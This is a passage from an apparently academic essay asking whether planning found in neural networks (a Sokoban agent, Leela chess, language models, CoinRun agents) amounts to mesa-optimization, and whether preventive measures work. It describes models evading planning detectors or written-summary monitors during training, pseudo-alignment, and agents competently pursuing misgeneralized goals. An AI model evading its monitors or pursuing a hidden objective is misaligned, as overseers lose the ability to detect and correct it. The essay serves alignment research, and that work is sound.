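where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A network can lower $D$ by not planning, or by planning in a form that the detector does not register. If planning helps with the task, the second kind of network also has a lower $L_{\text{task}}$, so training favours it wherever gradient descent can reach it.

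This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Heath summarizes as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Heath also cites Gao and colleagues, who found that when language models were trained against a learned reward, their performance by a more trustworthy standard first rose and then fell. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind.

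Their loan experiment shows that hidden information can get past a monitor in training, but not that the monitor's penalty caused the hiding. The model evaded the monitor while still using the applicant's nationality. But in one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's signal, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the nationality. It was apparently unlikely to mention it from the start.

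Using a detector to choose between finished networks weakens it, even if it plays no part in training. Suppose 90 of 100 networks plan, and a detector catches 90 percent of those and raises no false alarms. Nineteen networks pass, and nine of them plan, so almost half of the approved networks have the property the detector was meant to exclude, even though it made few mistakes. Training directly against the detector could raise that proportion much further, because gradient descent would change the networks in whatever way lowers the detector's reading.

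A detector of internal planning remains more useful as a check if it isn't used in training, but then it can only find planning, not prevent it. No one appears to have trained a network against such a detector, so we don't know how quickly it would fail.

### Narrow tasks and data

The last measure is to train systems only on tasks where search helps little. Hubinger and colleagues suggest replacing one general system with many separate AI services, each restricted to its own kind of task, that together could do the same work. They also expect fewer mesa-optimizers from tasks that don't involve modelling people.

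The formula for dividing optimization between training and the network shows both the appeal and the drawback of splitting the situations among narrower services. In the earlier illustration, $x$ bits of search requires $x^2/4$ bits of training. If there are 1,000 situations and a total training budget of 200,000 bits, twenty services could each handle 50 situations with a budget of 10,000 bits.

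| | Bits from search | Bits from tuning, per situation | Total per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty services | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| One general system | 894 | 0 | 894 |

Splitting the work greatly reduces the search in each system but doesn't eliminate it, and the general system does much better for the same budget. Two assumptions in the model exaggerate the difference: that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, and that the network has as much computation as it can use. The model still shows why developers would be reluctant to give up the general system.

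The evidence suggests that training on a narrow task is unlikely to prevent planning. Sokoban is about as narrow as a task can be, and planning arose there within a small fraction of training. Whether planning emerges depends on how many different responses a task needs, and a single game can need a great many. Narrowness may do more to limit what an objective could be about, since a network that has only seen boxes and walls has had no opportunity to learn an objective about people or computers.

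Something also has to coordinate the services. People can inspect the plan if a person or an ordinary program decides which service to call next, but a trained network in that role faces long and varied tasks, which favour learned planning. Restricting agents to well-understood environments or a safe set of actions presents a related difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues consider both restrictions sensible where possible, but note that the advanced agents developers are now building are not meant for such environments.

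### Which measures have evidence behind them

The evidence differs in kind as well as in strength.

| Measure | Closest evidence | What researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| No credit for later tokens | Myopic training of small language models and on artificial tasks | Preparation inside the network, and its value for performance |
| Short-sighted reward with approval | MONA, in two language tasks and a grid | Behaviour only |
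| Penalty on length | None | Nothing |
| Penalty on running time | Sokoban agents that paced although moves cost points | How agents gained extra time, not whether the penalty prevents planning |
| Training against a detector of planning | A monitor of written summaries in the loan task | Behaviour only |
| Narrow tasks | Sokoban and chess networks, which nobody trained as a test of prevention | Planning itself, which arose anyway |

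Premise 4 is that such measures reduce performance too much or fail. In tests of myopic training, the performance loss ranges from slight to severe on ordinary text and is very high on tasks that require preparation. The loss from MONA depends on how often the best strategy is one that no overseer would recognise, and nobody has measured this in a realistic setting. These results don't show that prevention is infeasible, but nobody has shown that either method prevents planning.

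Maar and colleagues found signs of rhyme planning in models with only 1 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues have already carried out myopic training at that size. One missing experiment is to train an ordinary and a myopic model of that size from scratch and run the same rhyme tests on both, which would take fairly little compute. If the myopic model still prepared for its rhymes, cutting the credit for later tokens would have failed to prevent even this simple planning.

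## Whether the planning found so far amounts to an objective of its own

According to premise 5, the planning that researchers have found either is mesa-optimization or grows into it. To judge this, we need to know what would count as the network's own objective.

Behavior alone can't show whether a network's planning amounts to an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, which a network uses to choose its outputs, from the behavioral objective, which an observer would infer from what the network does. They point out that even a brick arguably has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a brick.

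### Five requirements

A mesa-objective worth worrying about would have to meet five requirements.

- Separate objective: researchers can identify what the network aims at apart from the plan it is following, as one can tell a traveller's destination from the route.
- Selection: the network has several possible plans and picks among them by how well they serve the objective.
- Control: the selected plan determines the output, and other influences don't regularly override it.
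- Transfer: the network applies the same objective in unfamiliar situations, or uses the same planner for new goals.
- Persistence: the objective stays the same from one decision to the next.

The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires only that a network have a separate objective and select among options according to it. A network could meet that definition and still be harmless, so the other requirements concern whether the objective would matter outside the training task. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures "generalize to the real world".

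| Requirement | Sokoban agent | Leela | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate objective | Disputed | Estimates the chance of winning, because developers trained it to | None found |
| Selection | Paths compete and the strongest wins | Not shown | Two candidate rhymes at once, but no comparison shown |
| Control | Strong | Other preferences sometimes override the plan | Strong in some models and tasks, weak in others |
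| Transfer | Larger boards, same game | Chess only | Different mechanisms for different tasks |
| Persistence | Same aim on every move | Same preferences in every position | The longest clear plan lasts one line of verse |

### Two verdicts on the Sokoban agent

The DRC, the network trained on Sokoban, is the strongest candidate of the three. The same research group has reached two different conclusions about it.

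In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network scores its plans. They trained a probe to read the value of each plan, but the probe failed. They also compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm. If the network searched in a similar way, it should need the most extra time on the levels where A* examines the most positions, but they found no such correlation. Their probes sometimes showed the network dropping one plan for another, but they found no evidence that it held two plans at once. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, though they allowed that it might search with a different heuristic.

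Their 2025 study of the same network reached the opposite conclusion. By then, Taufeeque and colleagues had traced how paths grow, weaken and compete inside the network. They argue that a path's strength at each square works somewhat like a Q function, which in reinforcement learning gives the reward an agent can expect from taking a given action in a given state. The influence of targets and obstacles spreads along each path, so the strength of "right" at a box's square reflects where a push to the right would lead.

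The researchers conclude that "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist and that the DRC is one. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a talk on this work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues also call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but they are a little more guarded about the evidence, describing what they found in it as "sort of a value function".

The 2025 study settles part of the disagreement, and it is better evidence than the earlier study on whether the network selects among alternatives. The group's 2024 definition of search already allowed the competing plans to be incomplete, and the path segments found in 2025 fit that description. The earlier probe may have failed because it was designed to find one value per plan, whereas the network spreads path strengths over many squares.

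#### Do path strengths amount to an objective?

Each move loses 0.1 points, so a network that scored paths by expected reward would give longer paths lower values, but this network's path strengths don't reflect length. It still usually takes the shorter route because paths grow only a few squares at a time, so the shorter one generally connects first.

The researchers used this insight to make the network choose the worse of two routes. They built a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7, and filled in the network's memory beforehand so that each route lacked only its last two squares. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with a stronger activation. In a real game, the six extra pushes would lower the score by at least 0.6 points. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, the network chose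 the shorter one.

The network also has preferences unrelated to the reward. When two routes are equally good, it tends to choose "down" over "right" because the weights by which "down" reinforces itself are larger.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network's neglect of the step penalty as a benign departure from the reward. If the network has an objective, this is a small example of what Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment, in which a mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere. "Take the route that connects first" and "take the shortest route" nearly always give the same route on ordinary levels, and they differed only when researchers edited the network's memory.

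But the same results fit a network with no objective, only a procedure for growing paths that usually produces short ones. In the DRC, the number that represents "push right" at a given location also determines whether "right" is selected over "down". A researcher who changes that number changes both the plan and its score, so the score is not separate from the plan.

The locations of the targets are a better candidate for a separate objective, because the network stores them in their own channels. If researchers changed a target's location in those channels and the network planned a new route to the false location, that would be good evidence that it represents its destination separately from its route. The test would be difficult because the network keeps receiving an image of the board that shows the real target.

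The DRC therefore meets the 2019 definition only if a local strength counts as an objective function. That reading is defensible but generous. A similarly generous reading of "search" would include any transformer's attention layer, since it scans many inputs and weights some more than others.

#### Control, transfer and persistence

The DRC does better on control. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take a different action in 86.3 percent of cases, and editing the channels that hold only the next action did so in 99.7 percent.

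Transfer is more limited. In the 2024 study, the researchers replaced the network's final block, which accepts only boards of the original size, with small probes that work on any board. The modified network solved 221 of 486 levels that were no larger than the training boards, and 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. The network's planning therefore works on some larger puzzles, but these are all Sokoban puzzles with the same aim.

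The agent's aim is persistent, whether or not it is an objective in the strict sense. The agent heads for the targets on every move of every level.

### A plan that Leela does not follow

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined what happens when Leela's network computes a winning move but plays another. They used the logit lens, which takes the activations after a middle layer, switches off the contributions of all later layers and feeds the result to the network's output stage. This shows which move the network would play if it stopped at that layer.

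The researchers filtered puzzles in nearly the same way that Jenner and colleagues had to study look-ahead. They found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", which the middle layers solved but the final output did not, and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved in the ordinary way.

The look-ahead was intact. A probe could still read the player's next move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. In 61.6 percent of forgotten puzzles, the single attention weight that carries information back from that move had a larger effect than the head's other 4,095 weights combined. In 63.4 percent, the network still ranked the solution first after the last attention step, which means that much of the overriding happens in the very last stage of computation.

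In 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution requires the player to sacrifice material, and in 68.3 percent the network favoured a quiet move instead. The researchers compared the moves favoured at each layer and found that later layers put more weight on the safety of the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats. When they steered the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

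This is good evidence that a learned preference for safe play contributes to the overriding, although the steering did more than release suppressed plans. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. With steering, the network newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

#### The network's own estimate of winning

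Leela's network has a second output, the value head, which estimates who will win from a given position. In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, the value head gave the player a better chance after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The researchers had to input the position after each move to get these estimates. The network could rate the better outcome higher when given the resulting position, but its choice of move did not reflect that rating.

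Leela's value head is something like an objective that researchers can identify separately from any plan. However, Leela's developers trained it deliberately, and the network does not reliably use it to choose moves. In normal use, an external tree search combines the value head with the move probabilities, and with enough search the whole engine can again solve forgotten puzzles.

One possible explanation for the overriding was that the network had learned to match a training target that only roughly indicates the best move. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1 percent of its visits to the correct move, so training would have rewarded the solution if these positions had come up. The researchers think they most likely never came up. On this account, the network learned habits that work in ordinary games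 and also applied them in rare positions where they are wrong.

The forgotten puzzles suggest that look-ahead is one of several influences on the network's moves and does not serve a single objective. A preference for safety could in principle belong to a coherent objective, since a cautious player may have good reasons to decline a sacrifice. But 45.6 percent of these puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. Forcing checkmate is the safest thing a player can do, so in these positions the network's caution works against winning, which is the reason to be cautious.

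This weakens premise 5, but it also makes planning harder to rule out from behaviour. A network that plays a poor move may still have computed the good one, and a small change to its activations can make it play the good one.

### Language models

Language models are the hardest of the three systems to assess because the experiments on them tested for planned words, not objectives. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplets, the nearest thing to an objective is "make this line rhyme", which the model takes from the poem it is continuing and which lasts only until the poem ends.

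Overriding may happen in language models too. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which the middle layers held a correct answer but the late layers replaced it, in one case because the prompt contained false examples and in another because the model tended to agree with the user. So even if a language model computes a plan, its other tendencies may determine what it writes.

### Goals without planning, and optimization without goals

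Planning and objectives also come apart in other systems, in both directions.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They had apparently learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

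In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

These agents look as if they have objectives of their own. The researchers make this precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. Let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ its probability if the agent is only following a fixed rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in a new environment and, on average,

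$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

For an agent in a small grid that went to where the goal used to be, this comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was 0.07.

This test uses only the agent's path, so a table that listed the right move for every square could pass it. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their experiments do not demonstrate it. The experiments also do not show that the agents plan, since an agent needs very little knowledge of the future to go right and jump over what is in the way.

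CoinRun gives a second example of a value estimate that doesn't match behaviour. The training method uses a critic, which estimates future reward, to train the part of the network that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to places just before the end wall, with no noticeable difference whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, leaving the places the critic valued most. A researcher who took the critic's estimate for the agent's objective would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

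#### Optimizing while reading

The opposite case is a network that optimizes an explicit objective without planning any actions. Language models can often learn a new task from examples in their prompt, without changing their parameters. To find out how, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences of numbers (*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, 2023). In the simplest sequences, a single hidden rule turns each item into the next, and each sequence has a different rule.

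They concluded that the trained network builds a small model of the rule as it reads, and improves it by something close to gradient descent. If $\Phi$ stands for the small model's parameters, the network reduces

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\right\|^2,$$

which measures how badly the small model would have predicted the items so far.

For example, in the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, $\Phi$ is a single number, and its correct value is 2. Starting from 0, gradient descent with a step size of 1/42 moves $\Phi$ to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The prediction for the next item rises from 0 to 8, then 12, then 14, approaching the correct answer of 16.

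Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified attention layer can take one such step, and that many layers together can come close to the best value of $\Phi$. The network first has to pair each item with the one before it, because these pairs are the examples it learns from. Probes on the trained networks showed that the early layers do this.

This mesa-objective is easier to identify than anything in the DRC, because researchers can write it down separately from the solution. The process also counts as optimization under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which includes learning algorithms because they search through possible parameters. But the objective is only to fit the numbers the network has already received. The network does not choose actions or try to bring anything about, so Taufeeque and colleagues do not regard it as agentic.

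It is unclear how far the result extends to real language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, finds overwhelming evidence that transformers can solve simple learning tasks in this way. But it treats the range of mesa-objectives they can support as a key unknown, and it reports that researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers use even for linear regression.

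A measure that removed all planning might not prevent the CoinRun agent's failure, and removing all internal optimization might also remove useful and apparently harmless learning from examples.

### How much the reply establishes

The main reply is that the planning found so far is shallow, is tied to one domain, and lacks a coherent objective. The planning is shallow in most of the language models but not in the DRC, and it is tied to one domain in both the DRC and Leela. The lack of a coherent objective is clearest in Leela and still disputed in the DRC.

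One version of the reply holds that networks contain rules of thumb that approximate search, because a network that runs its layers once would need a new copy of a search step in each layer and could probably use that space better by learning shortcuts.

Leela fits this explanation fairly well because it has specialised look-ahead for common tactics and competing preferences. The DRC fits it less well because it reuses the same weights at every tick and has learned a fairly regular procedure. People who defend this version of the reply accept that they would have to rethink it if designs became more recurrent. The looped language models described earlier are such designs.

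They also expect mesa-optimization to increase gradually, as rules of thumb come to resemble search more closely. This is partly reassuring, because researchers would have time to study weak forms before strong ones appeared. But it also means today's planning could be an early stage of mesa-optimization, and there may be no clear sign when a network moves from planning to mesa-optimization.

#### Small models and future depth

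Most of the networks that researchers have examined closely are small or old, so their limits don't show how far planning can develop in much larger networks trained on more varied tasks.

This counterargument removes one reason to be confident that hidden planning will stay shallow, but it doesn't show that planning will deepen. The results for language models and graph problems of different sizes don't settle how deep hidden planning will become.

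#### Ingredients in separate systems

Another answer is that training has already produced most of the components of a mesa-optimizer without anyone specifying them. The DRC learned a partial model of its world and a process in which plans compete. Von Oswald and colleagues' transformers learned to optimize an explicit objective, and the CoinRun agents learned to pursue the wrong thing competently. Each component presumably arose because it improved the training score, so a system that would benefit from all of them might learn them all.

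But no known network has them all, and the DRC suggests one reason they might not combine. Short routes were useful to the DRC, and training could have given it a measure of length for comparing them. Instead, its preference for short routes came from the way paths grow, which was good enough in a game whose aim never changes. Representing an explicit objective uses some of a network's capacity, and a network with one fixed aim can build that aim into its procedure instead.

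Unlike the DRC, a general assistant receives a new aim with every request. Keeping the aim separate from the planner would let the same planner serve many aims, so training could produce the separate objective that the DRC may lack. That objective would come from the user's request, however, and would change with the next one. It would become a worrying mesa-objective only if the system persistently planned for something other than what the user had asked. This could happen if the system had learned a way of interpreting requests that, like the CoinRun agent's goal, matched what was intended only during training.

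This is the most plausible route from planning to mesa-optimization that the evidence suggests, but it is still a conjecture. Its first half, that varied goals favour a reusable planner, has some support from theory about when planning is useful. Nobody has observed the second half in a network whose plans researchers can read.

#### Harm without coherence

A system does not need a coherent objective to do harm. Langosco and colleagues warn that an agent that capably pursues an incorrect goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whether it represents the goal explicitly or merely behaves as if it had one. Sandmann and colleagues add that abilities hidden behind other preferences may surface when a model receives unusual or hostile inputs.

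This is a good reason not to treat the reply as a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't fix the argument about mesa-optimizers. If systems without mesa-objectives can be dangerous, preventing mesa-objectives matters less than the argument assumes, and so does showing that prevention is infeasible. Incoherence also limits some kinds of harm, because a system whose plans serve different ends in different situations is less likely to work towards one end for months or resist correction to protect it.

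### Prevention and its real target

If the planning found so far is not mesa-optimization, failing to prevent it does not count as failing to prevent mesa-optimization. The results for the Sokoban agents and Leela are evidence against measures meant to stop planning, but only weak evidence about measures meant to stop a planner from acquiring its own objective, because these networks might never have acquired one anyway.

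For the same reason, the reply offers no evidence that prevention works. If a network would not have developed a mesa-objective under ordinary training, we can't learn from it whether myopic training or MONA would have prevented one.

The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed the training data. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result: an agent trained with coins placed throughout the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. Varied training can therefore change what an agent appears to pursue without making it less capable. But changing what an agent pursues is closer to aligning an objective than to preventing one, and neither experiment tested whether the agent had an internal objective.

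A proper test would need a network that reliably acquires a mesa-objective under ordinary training. The DRC could be a starting point, since researchers can already read its plans. They could train it on levels where the targets are always on the right, so that "push boxes onto targets" and "push boxes to the right" earn nearly the same reward, and then move the targets. If the network's paths still grew from the right, it would be planning towards the wrong goal, and researchers could see this in the paths. They could then repeat the training with each preventive measure and check whether the misdirected planning still appeared. The network is small enough to train many times, though a measure that worked in Sokoban might fail in a general assistant.
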